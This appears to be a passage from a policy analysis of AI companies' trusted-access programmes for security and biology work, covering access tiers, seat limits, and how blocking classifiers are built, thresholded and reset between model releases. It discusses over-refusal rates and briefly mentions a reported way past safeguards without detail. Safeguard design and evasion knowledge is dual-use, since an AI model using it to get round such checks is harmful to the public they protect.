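|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Organisations only: testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Organisations only: teams with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
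| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Seats | No default limit; an individual's grant covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the security work | Proof of an established testing business, or of a security programme and a qualified team | Proof of authority to test such systems, list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
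| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unusable.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An in-house team must name its leader, give its rough size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It must also document its employer's security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers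 and supply a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Most of this evidence shows that an applicant really does the work, but it is less useful for judging how well the applicant would protect its access. To address this, Anthropic has applicants attest to a set of security controls. In the Red Team tier, these include background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An attestation is the applicant's own word, so a careless firm with good testers could still gain access.

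Seat limits reduce the number of accounts that an intruder could steal. In the hospital example, each seat had a 0.05% chance of abuse per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one seat is abused in a year is about 3.7% with 75 seats and about 1.2% with 25. But seat limits don't reduce how much an intruder can do with one stolen seat. If a successor model halved the time needed to write an exploit, Anthropic would have to halve the number of seats to keep expected harm constant through seat limits alone. Anthropic kept the same limits for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

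### What existing members kept

Anthropic set out the transition rules in the 24 October version of its help page. Members of Glasswing and the old Cyber Verification Program did not have to reapply. They kept access to the models they were already using, under the terms they had already accepted. For the newer models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would move each member to "the relevant new program tier".

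A team could therefore hold two sets of terms at once, for example using Opus 5 under its old approval and security requirements, and Opus 5.5 under the rules of its new tier. This spared teams an interruption in the middle of a project, but the arrangement lasts only as long as Anthropic offers the older models.

Glasswing members went into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, but a software maker that joined Glasswing to scan its own code may not need permission to attack power grids. By December, Anthropic was telling new applicants that most critical infrastructure organisations doing defensive work did not need Specialized Access, so some founding partners might not qualify if they applied today. Anthropic has not said publicly whether the 25-seat limit applies to them.

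Anthropic gave no rule for choosing the relevant tier for members of the old Cyber Verification Program. Their single approval could cover work that Anthropic has since split between the Defense and Red Team tiers, which have very different entry requirements.

### Whether a grant covers the next model

In October, Anthropic promised that every tier would include new models, but it also said that Glasswing members entering Specialized Access did not need reapproval "for current models". Specialized Access will therefore include the next model, though a former Glasswing member may have to pass another review before using it. Anthropic reviews organisations for this tier together with the US government, so the decision might not be the company's alone.

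Mythos 5.2 was the first successor model to which the promise applied. Anthropic released it about five weeks after the merger and by 2 December listed it in every tier, with no separate approval. Access carried over better for Anthropic's members than it did for OpenAI's Red customers with GPT-6 Cyber, and the large gain on CyScenarioBench suggests that Anthropic was willing to waive separate approval for more than minor updates. This is still only one release, and Anthropic might decide differently for a model with a much greater advance in hacking ability.

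In the 2 December version, Anthropic had removed the section on existing members, including the sentence about reapproval. Former Glasswing members could no longer look up whether their approval extended beyond the October models. Anthropic had also removed its list of reasons for rejecting organisations.

The December wording keeps the promise about future models but limits it to three model families. Each tier now covers "Claude Mythos, Opus, and Sonnet models starting with" the named versions. The October promise had no such limit. If Anthropic launched a stronger family under another name, as it did with Mythos in April, the December wording would not cover it. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, which may just be tidier drafting.

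Another change favours members. In October Anthropic reserved a general right to review, narrow or withdraw a grant. In December it limited that right to cases of activity that violates its policies, although it would still act "in our sole discretion". Read literally, the December wording no longer allows Anthropic to narrow a grant just because a new model is more dangerous.

Anthropic has not published how large an improvement in a successor model, if any, would lead to a new review, or whether members could use the new model while they waited. It also has not promised that a tier will permit the same work when the model changes.

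### A penetration-testing firm after the merger

A hypothetical firm on Claude's Team plan employs 72 penetration testers and three administrators who do no testing. In September Anthropic approved the firm at the old single level, and its testers have since used Opus 5 to break into clients' systems with the clients' permission. In October Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, which is better at this work, and the firm wants to switch.

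The firm can keep using Opus 5 as before. For Opus 5.5 it must fit into one of the three tiers, and only Red Team Access matches its work. Defense Access would let its staff validate a vulnerability but not run a penetration test. Specialized Access is for testers of critical systems whose work Red Team Access still blocks. If Anthropic treated Defense as the "relevant" tier, the firm could do less with the newer model than with the older one, much like Blue users who moved from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol.

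Under the December rules, the firm's Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. To get Red Team Access, the firm needs an Enterprise plan or an account in Claude Console, Anthropic's service for programmers. A Console account counts as a separate organisation, and approval does not transfer between accounts. If the firm opens one, it has to apply again, even though Anthropic told existing members in October that they did not need to.

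The firm holds a testing accreditation, which is enough evidence of its work, and it attests to the security controls. If it qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic gives it that tier while reviewing the rest of the application. The firm can then analyse malware with Opus 5.5 but has to keep running its penetration tests on Opus 5. If Anthropic turns it down for Red Team Access, it keeps Defense Access and may reapply after seven days. It cannot correct or withdraw a submitted application, so a mistake on the form could delay it by the whole review period and another week.

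Even with Red Team Access, this firm would need a second approval to serve clients, because every tier by default covers only work on a member's own systems. The second approval would let it offer a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and clients receive only finished results, such as a report. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team Access before applying, the two approvals will take at least three weeks in total, even if Anthropic meets its targets. Serving clients without the second approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

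Once it has Red Team Access in Claude Console, the firm is exactly at the 75-seat limit, because its 3 administrators count as seats in addition to the other 72. If it hires another tester and adds them to a workspace, a section of the account with its own members and settings, it will have 76 seats, and every workspace will lose its special access until somebody removes a seat. All the firm's testers will then have to stop work that depends on that access, including those in workspaces that nobody changed.

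This rule gives administrators a strong reason to keep count of seats, and it prevents a firm from gradually sharing its access with people Anthropic never considered, though members may already add only people from the team named in the application. But Anthropic could do the same by refusing to add the 76th seat. Suspending everyone treats a clerical error like misuse and could interrupt a team's work at a bad time.

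Individuals, including penetration testers who work alone, can apply only for Defense Access, whatever their record. A lone tester with an old approval can keep testing on the older models, but to do the same work on the new ones, the tester must apply as a registered business with at least two certified testers, or with one of the proofs that established firms use.

### Disputes over who gets in

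Anthropic's reason for involving the US government dates from the launch of Glasswing, when Anthropic described securing critical infrastructure as a national security priority for democratic countries. Officials may also know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out. But Anthropic has not published the criteria for the joint review or said whether the government can veto an applicant, so an organisation that fails the review would not know whose decision to challenge.

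Foreign organisations have more at stake in this arrangement. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did receive access to Mythos Preview, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to admit more organisations, both American and foreign. But its possible reasons for refusal included an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel the organisation to give access.

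These concerns are sensible for a company that cannot monitor what happens inside a foreign office. A foreign power company could reply that its access depends on the US government. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic restored it first to a set of US organisations. A foreign utility that plans its defences around Mythos has to accept the risk of losing access through a decision in which it has no say.

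Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In October it explained that such organisations were more likely to pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. The concern is reasonable, but military networks need defending too, and a contractor that only patches an army's logistics software would face the same caution as one that builds weapons. By December Anthropic had removed the explanation from its help page and was inviting government red teams to apply for Red Team Access. It has not said whether the caution still applies to those teams.

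The longest-running complaint is about smaller organisations. In its first weeks, Glasswing limited what members could share about the flaws they found. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic loosened the limits amid this pressure. After the June expansion, a researcher told IT Brew that it was a "huge, open question" how much the programme would help people and organisations with fewer resources. State and local governments could get credits and training under a separate scheme, but StateScoop reported that these were for Anthropic's public models.

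Anthropic agreed that the need extended well beyond the programme's membership, estimating in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it responded by offering Mythos 5's output more widely than the model itself. Anthropic argued that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas a customer who receives only a suggested patch cannot ask it for an exploit. Enterprise customers could now scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for organisations helping to secure open-source software.

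The October merger went further by letting individuals and small teams apply for Mythos itself through Defense Access. This substantially answers the complaint, since a volunteer maintainer can now use the same model a bank uses. On the cheapest eligible plan, however, the maintainer has to buy usage credits to run Mythos and cannot get permission for penetration testing.

More access may not help small organisations much if they cannot fix what the model finds. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expected the true number to be several times higher, but the total comes from its own survey of a limited number of partners. Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, relays two less favourable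 figures from the technology news site *The Register*. Only 516 of the 5,674 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's data were listed as patched, and attackers had exploited fewer than 0.5% (at most one) of the 225 flaws linked to Anthropic that a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck tracked.

Anthropic replied that fewer than half of its partners had reported on patches, so the first figure is too low. The second figure could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders reached them before attackers did. Even if the true number of patches were several times higher, thousands of the confirmed flaws would remain unpatched. A maintainer who works alone may need help fixing flaws more than a better tool for finding new ones.

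## Resetting blocking classifiers for a new model

In Anthropic's tiers and in OpenAI's Blue tier, what a member can do depends largely on how the company sets its blocking classifiers. But a setting that suited one model may block too much or too little on its successor. The company then has to reset the classifier or its threshold, which is the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Members may learn about the new setting only when a request fails.

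### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds blocking classifiers. The process starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that separates permitted content from restricted content. In the version for chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while restricted content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals and scale up their production.

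A language model without the usual safety training then writes requests and answers to fit each rule. Anthropic translates and rephrases these examples to produce more, adds simulated attempts to get around the safeguard, and mixes in harmless material from contractors. It trains smaller language models on this data. Because the labels come from the rules, the company can reset a classifier between releases by changing a rule, generating new examples and retraining, without waiting for real misuse to accumulate.

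The 2025 system used two classifiers. One scored the request, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the answer's score crossed the threshold, the system stopped the answer there. In one round of testing, a fault in the software around the classifiers let up to 128 more tokens through after an answer had been flagged.

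Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing many pairs of values, one for each classifier, and keeping the pair that caught the largest share of harmful attempts while holding false blocks under fixed limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the system's refusal rate could exceed the unguarded model's by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the limit was 5 points. Requests from security or biology specialists probably look more like those in OR-Bench, where the limit was ten times looser.

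In early results, the false-block rate depended heavily on the design. A prototype built for maximum protection refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved system covering the same broad subject, weapons of mass destruction, refused about 1.74%. A narrower one, for chemical weapons only, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped more than 95% of the harmful test attempts, whereas the model alone stopped 14%. Sharma and colleagues made these improvements by describing many more permitted topics in the constitution, recalibrating the thresholds and varying the training examples more. They also found that false blocks increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

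### A cheaper design that is tied to one model

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each answer together with the request that led to it. Some answers look harmless without the request. The exchange classifier gave better protection but used about 50% more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones.

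In the final version, the cheap screen is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of these to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model has already done most of the computing, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training on averages over 16 tokens makes it less likely that one odd word will trigger a block. In the live test, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined the two scores:

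final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| System | Computing cost, with separate classifiers as 100 | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran as a shadow deployment, scoring requests without affecting users. Cunningham and colleagues compared the 0.05% in that row with the 0.38% from 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement if the earlier figure counts conversations and the later one counts single requests, since a conversation can contain many requests. The saving in computing is easier to accept. The final system uses about a fortieth as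 much computing as the exchange classifier alone.

Under the new design, Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model, because a probe is fitted to one model's activations and another model's will differ. It also has to check how to combine the new probe with the second classifier, although a classifier that reads only text can at least run unchanged on the next model. Training is fairly light, as the probe needed only about a quarter of the available examples. Checking may take longer, especially for scientists' requests, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

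### The same threshold on a different model

Classifiers set to the same false-block target can block different shares of live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, about half as much. A company could therefore truthfully tell its members that it had kept "the same false-block target" even if the number of blocks had doubled or halved.

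Longer outputs have a more direct effect. The system stops an answer if its score crosses the threshold at any point, so a longer answer is more likely to be blocked. Suppose a harmless 1,000-token answer has a 0.01% chance of being blocked. If a new model writes 300,000 tokens to complete a large task, the chance rises to about 3% with the same classifier and threshold, assuming each 1,000-token passage carries the same independent risk.

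New models can take on larger tasks than earlier ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to convert a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Work on that scale is likely to involve login code and security patches, even if the user has no interest in security. If a classifier was tuned on short conversations, its tuning data includes little work like this, and a block halfway through a long task disrupts more of the user's work than a block on a single question.

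A harmful request that the classifier misses can also do more damage with a new model, because the misuser gets the use of its stronger abilities. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a security test, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, and 85.1% on a protein-design test, up from 79.1%.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another measure from the new model's system card. Expert teams prepared technical reports with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing them without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. By this measure the new model helped about 1.8 times as much, but time saved is a poor proxy for harm. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Opus 5.5 also belongs to a different model family, so this does not compare a Mythos model with its direct predecessor.

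Sometimes the definition of harm changes. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Once those models can easily find a flaw, discovering it becomes ordinary defensive work. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. A model that revealed it in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but today every scanner can detect it. A company that never updated its rules would keep blocking defenders from work that attackers could do with another tool.

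### What it costs to keep risk constant

Here is a simple hypothetical example of how large these effects could be. Suppose that scores for benign and harmful requests both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that harmful requests score 3 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that blocks 1% of benign requests will then miss 25% of harmful ones.

The expected harm from a group of users is proportional to

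how often they send harmful requests × the share the classifier misses × the harm from each miss

If a new model doubles the harm from each miss, the company has to halve its miss rate from 25% to 12.5% to keep total harm unchanged. With the same classifier, it can only do this by lowering the threshold, which raises false blocks to about 3.2%. But if vetted users send harmful requests a third as often as the public, the company can miss 37.5% of their harmful requests on the same new model, because 2 × 1/3 × 37.5% brings the total back to 25%. It can then raise the threshold for those users, which lowers false blocks to about 0.4%.

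| | Misses | Threshold, in standard deviations above the benign average | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, public | 25% | 2.33 | 1% |
| New model, public | 12.5% | 1.85 | 3.2% |
| New model, vetted users | 37.5% | 2.68 | 0.4% |

Over 10,000 benign requests, a member of the public would go from 100 false blocks to about 320, while a vetted user would have about 37. This is a good argument for trusted access, because vetting users prevents more false blocks as models become more dangerous.

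The company could also improve the classifier itself by retraining it. To cut misses to 12.5% while keeping false blocks at 1%, retraining would need to widen the gap between the average scores from 3 standard deviations to about 3.5. Moving the threshold doesn't change this gap, so it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The calculation underestimates how often vetted users are wrongly blocked, because it assumes that their benign requests score like everyone else's. A penetration tester's ordinary work looks much more like an attack. If such requests score 1 standard deviation higher on average, the old model's threshold blocks about 9% of the tester's legitimate requests, compared with 1% of the public's. On the new model, even the relaxed threshold for vetted users blocks about 4.6% of the tester's legitimate requests.

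To bring the tester's rate down to 1%, the company would have to miss about 63% of harmful requests. This would keep risk constant only if vetted users sent harmful requests about a fifth as often as the public, so the company would need better vetting to justify the looser setting. It is hard to establish whether the true ratio is a third, a fifth or a hundredth. Much of the misuse in a carefully checked tier might come from account theft, which may happen once in several years and then produce many harmful requests in a day.

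A company that monitors only false blocks can miss a serious change. Suppose a new model's harmful outputs are less like the examples the classifier was trained on, and the gap between harmful and harmless scores shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 2.7. Misses then rise from 25% to about 35%, but false blocks stay at 1%, so users have no new reason to complain.

### How many requests it takes to check

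To know whether a reset has worked, the company has to measure its false-block rate on requests that someone has confirmed are benign. The standard formula for the number required is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate of 1%, measured to within 0.2 points, the answer is about 9,500 requests. The classifier would block about 95 of them.

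For this reason, published figures can be less exact than they look. The 2025 increase of 0.38 points came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Treated as a simple proportion, it has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points either way. That is precise enough for deciding whether a system is usable, but not for determining whether the next version is slightly stricter.

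It may be hard to collect 9,500 requests from a small tier. If 20 approved users each send 20 a day, collection takes 24 working days. Mythos 5.2 arrived about five weeks after Anthropic opened its new tiers with Mythos 5.1, so a measurement of Mythos 5.1 would have been ready only shortly before 5.2 replaced it. Labelling the requests at two minutes each would also take one reviewer about eight working weeks, and the reviewer has to know enough about security or biology to recognise honest work.

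Requests from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With 25 users sending 380 requests each, even a correlation of 0.01 between one user's results makes the 9,500 requests equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. The margin of error then grows from 0.2 points to more than 0.4. More requests from the same 25 people would help only a little, so the company would do better to find more people.

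Comparing two models is about as demanding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false blocks from 1% to 1.5%, the company would need about 7,700 labelled requests on each model. Members would probably notice the rise first, because a team that sends 10,000 benign requests a month would have 50 more of them blocked.

Misses are easier to estimate, in principle. Measuring a 25% miss rate to within 5 points takes only about 290 harmful examples, which the company can generate itself, though these may not resemble what a real misuser would send. A company can therefore publish a precise catch rate while having only a vague idea of how often its classifier interrupts a small group of specialists.

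The company could first run the new classifier in a shadow deployment, recording what it would have blocked in approved users' traffic for a few weeks and adjusting it before switching it on. It could also keep a fixed set of legitimate tasks for each tier, such as 500 penetration-testing requests, and run them on each new model. That would be too few to measure the rate of wrongful blocks precisely, but enough to reveal a large change before users run into it.

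### Anthropic's resets between June and November

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Most biology and chemistry requests triggered a fallback, including harmless ones.

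Fable 5 almost certainly blocked more than Sonnet 4.5, since its classifiers covered security and far more biology, but the 5% and 0.05% figures don't show how much more. The 5% for Fable 5 counts sessions, while the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 counts requests. At 0.05% per request, a session of 100 requests has about a 4.9% chance of containing at least one block. The 5% also includes sessions in which Anthropic was right to block a request, so it isn't a false-block rate.

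Some of the false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Enlarging the margin corresponds to lowering the threshold in the illustration above.

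Anthropic later published a list of what the security classifiers were meant to block and allow. They should block ransomware and sabotage, which offer little to defenders. They should also block penetration testing and exploit writing, which professionals do every day, until the company has better ways to limit such work to known users. They should allow debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart, so a block on any of these is a mistake or a side effect of the margin. Lower-risk work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, falls between these groups. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked "a large fraction" of them.

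The first reset came three weeks after the launch. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards, which led the government to restrict the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more benign coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same flaws. So the reset made the model less useful to ordinary programmers while removing little danger, though restoring access to the model may still have justified it.

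By contrast, the second reset, on 7 August, made the classifier less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to spell out benign uses in detail, asking experts for comments, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. The company then checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The underlying model had not changed, so a company can recalibrate its classifier without waiting for a new release.

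Patients, students and doctors gained most. Fable 5 still fell back to another model for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for their research. An average reduction of 85% can therefore include a group that saw hardly any improvement. By August the fallback model was Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which made each remaining block a little less disruptive.

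Each of the two announcements gave a figure for only one kind of error. In June Anthropic published how often the new classifier caught the reported technique, but not how many more benign requests it flagged. In August it published the drop in fallbacks, but not the change in misses. Without figures for both kinds of error, outsiders cannot tell whether a reset improved the classifier or just moved the threshold. The August reset probably did improve it, because Anthropic says it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, but the company has not published the data on misses needed to confirm this.

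The table separates what the companies measured from what they stated in general terms.

| Model or change | Published figure | General statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, launch on 9 June | Classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions | Stricter than ideal; most biology and chemistry blocked |
| Fable 5, security reset announced 30 June | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked | More benign coding and debugging flagged |
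| Fable 5, biology reset on 7 August | Biology fallbacks down about 85% in testing | Still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | No block rate in Anthropic's comparison with 5.2 | Opus 5.5's security and protein-design scores are "without safeguards" |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | Science score of 74.6%, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 | "Strong" security and biology safeguards |
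| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | No refusal rate in OpenAI's safety overview | More conservative refusals for users flagged as high risk |

The word "strong" comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The science scores are the closest thing to a measurement for Fable 5.2, but they capture something narrower than a block rate. The 0.7-point gap is the net loss on one set of tasks. It does not count interruptions the model recovered from, and the result might be very different for security work.

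All the block and fallback figures in the table describe Fable 5, which has the public safeguards. A penetration tester with Red Team Access would want to know how often Mythos 5.2 blocks authorised testing and how that compares with Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic gave members both block rates and their sample sizes at each release, they could plan an upgrade instead of discovering its effects in the middle of a job.

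### Refusals that tighten for flagged users

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's own refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For these users, Astra declines a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence.

This reverses trusted access by tightening safeguards for people who have attracted suspicion. Roughly the same arithmetic applies. If flagged users send harmful requests four times as often as the public, keeping risk constant on the old model in the illustration would require a miss rate of about 6%, and the false-block rate would rise to about 7%. That burden is reasonable if most of the flags are correct, but otherwise it falls particularly on security researchers, because their legitimate work most resembles misuse.

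This approach lets everyone else keep the normal boundary. A company with only one setting would have to tighten it for all users after a rise in misuse. But the adjustment is trained into the model, so OpenAI would have to repeat the training and testing for each successor. A customer whose requests start to fail also may not know whether the cause is the new model, the tier or a flag on the account.

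OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) that it had found in earlier rounds, to check that old weaknesses had not returned. Approved users would benefit if OpenAI also kept the legitimate requests that earlier models had wrongly refused and tried them on each new model. OpenAI reported that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, but its overview gives no rates for either.

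### A pause until the filters improve

On 30 November Anthropic paused general release of its new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) says that Anthropic must develop better internal systems to flag harmful use before it ends the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

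This reverses the choice Anthropic made in June. It released Fable 5 with very broad classifiers, and accepted the false blocks, because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Now the company would rather delay a model than release it with filters it considers inadequate. One possible reason is that relying on broad classifiers causes more false blocks as models improve. In the illustration, doubling the harm per miss raised false blocks from 1% to 3.2%, and doubling it again would raise them to about 7%. At some point, a public model with a wide enough safety margin is no longer much use for security or biology.

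Anthropic has reassigned staff to support the release pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. This delay affects when that model will exist and is separate from the release pause, which affects who may use it.

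The pause covers general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to approved organisations first, as it did with Mythos Preview. Approved users would then be further ahead of the public than they are now, when both use the same underlying model. But a restricted release would make the classifiers harder to tune. Anthropic could test a new classifier on the public's requests to Fable 5.2, but those would not show what people would ask a stronger model or how it would answer. Only approved users' requests would show that, and these users may be too few and their work too specialised to show how often the classifier would block everyone else.

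## Biology laboratories and the models they may use

Even after Anthropic's August reset, professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for their research. A company can give these researchers a frontier model either by training a specialist model and offering it only to approved laboratories, or by relaxing the safeguards on a general-purpose model for them. OpenAI does both, while Anthropic only relaxes safeguards. The choice matters most during an upgrade, when the company has to rebuild the specialist model or reset the safeguards on the general one.

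### Why biology has strict limits

Helpful and harmful research in biology often involve the same steps. Anthropic gave two examples in August. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that reads only the request has little evidence of the user's purpose. Anthropic added that skilled attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

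Anthropic's assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the user could not find elsewhere. The company also cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That assessment is a good reason for caution, but identity checks alone may not be enough, because a state programme could apply through a real institute with real publications. A company therefore has to examine an applicant's projects and controls as well as its identity.

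The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological risks, has listed possible requirements for a biosecurity seal of approval. One is that an institution should check its own research for especially dangerous pathogens and dual-use experiments, and have a plan to reduce the risk of each. This makes sense because even an honest university may not know about every risky project in its buildings.

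### Three programmes

OpenAI launched its specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, on 16 April, at first only for enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). By 28 November it offered the model in two tiers, Rosalind Discovery for everyday scientific work and Rosalind Research for "frontier biological work", according to its help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. The help page gives no reason, but OpenAI may trust Research organisations more because it has examined them more closely.

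OpenAI's other programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, covers its mainline (general-purpose) models. The entry terms are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

Anthropic began its Life Sciences Verification Program with a few participants, whom it enrolled in partnership with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research "while all other safeguards remain in place". In September, R&D World described the programme as open by invitation to selected US organisations. By 25 November, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply.

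The table gives OpenAI's rules for GPT-Rosalind as of 28 November. The entry criteria come from the 27 July version of OpenAI's *Request access* form, and the Trusted Access terms are from 1 September. Anthropic's terms come from its announcements up to 25 November.

| | GPT-Rosalind | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | An authorised member of an organisation, or the head of a US university laboratory | An authorised representative of an organisation | Life-science professionals |
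| Entry criteria | Research with clear public benefit, misconduct reporting, controls on insiders, a person accountable for safety, secure accounts | Verified identity and affiliation, research that fits the institution's mission, controls on insiders | Vetting; Anthropic's announcements list no detailed criteria |
| Work that opens up | Discovery: reviewing literature, analysing data, planning experiments. Research: more advanced biology | Activities in the approved application, such as vaccine development or genomics | Professional life-science research and development |
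| Still off limits | Access for outsiders, customer-facing products | Activities outside the approved application | Work that the other safeguards block, including restricted cyber work |
| How approval is written | For a tier, with limits on who gets the newest model | For "mainline models", with none named | For Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with no promise about future ones |

Anthropic has also offered a narrower kind of approval, for individual projects. In a grant scheme for rare-disease research, which took applications until 2 August, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. One project is easier to judge than a whole laboratory, but the laboratory has to ask again for each new project.

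### Upgrading a specialist model

Even at launch, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, on only 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests research tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols. In another test, which used unpublished RNA sequences, OpenAI compared the best of ten GPT-Rosalind submissions with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at generating new sequences. Because OpenAI counted only the best submissions, a scientist who runs the model once should expect weaker results.

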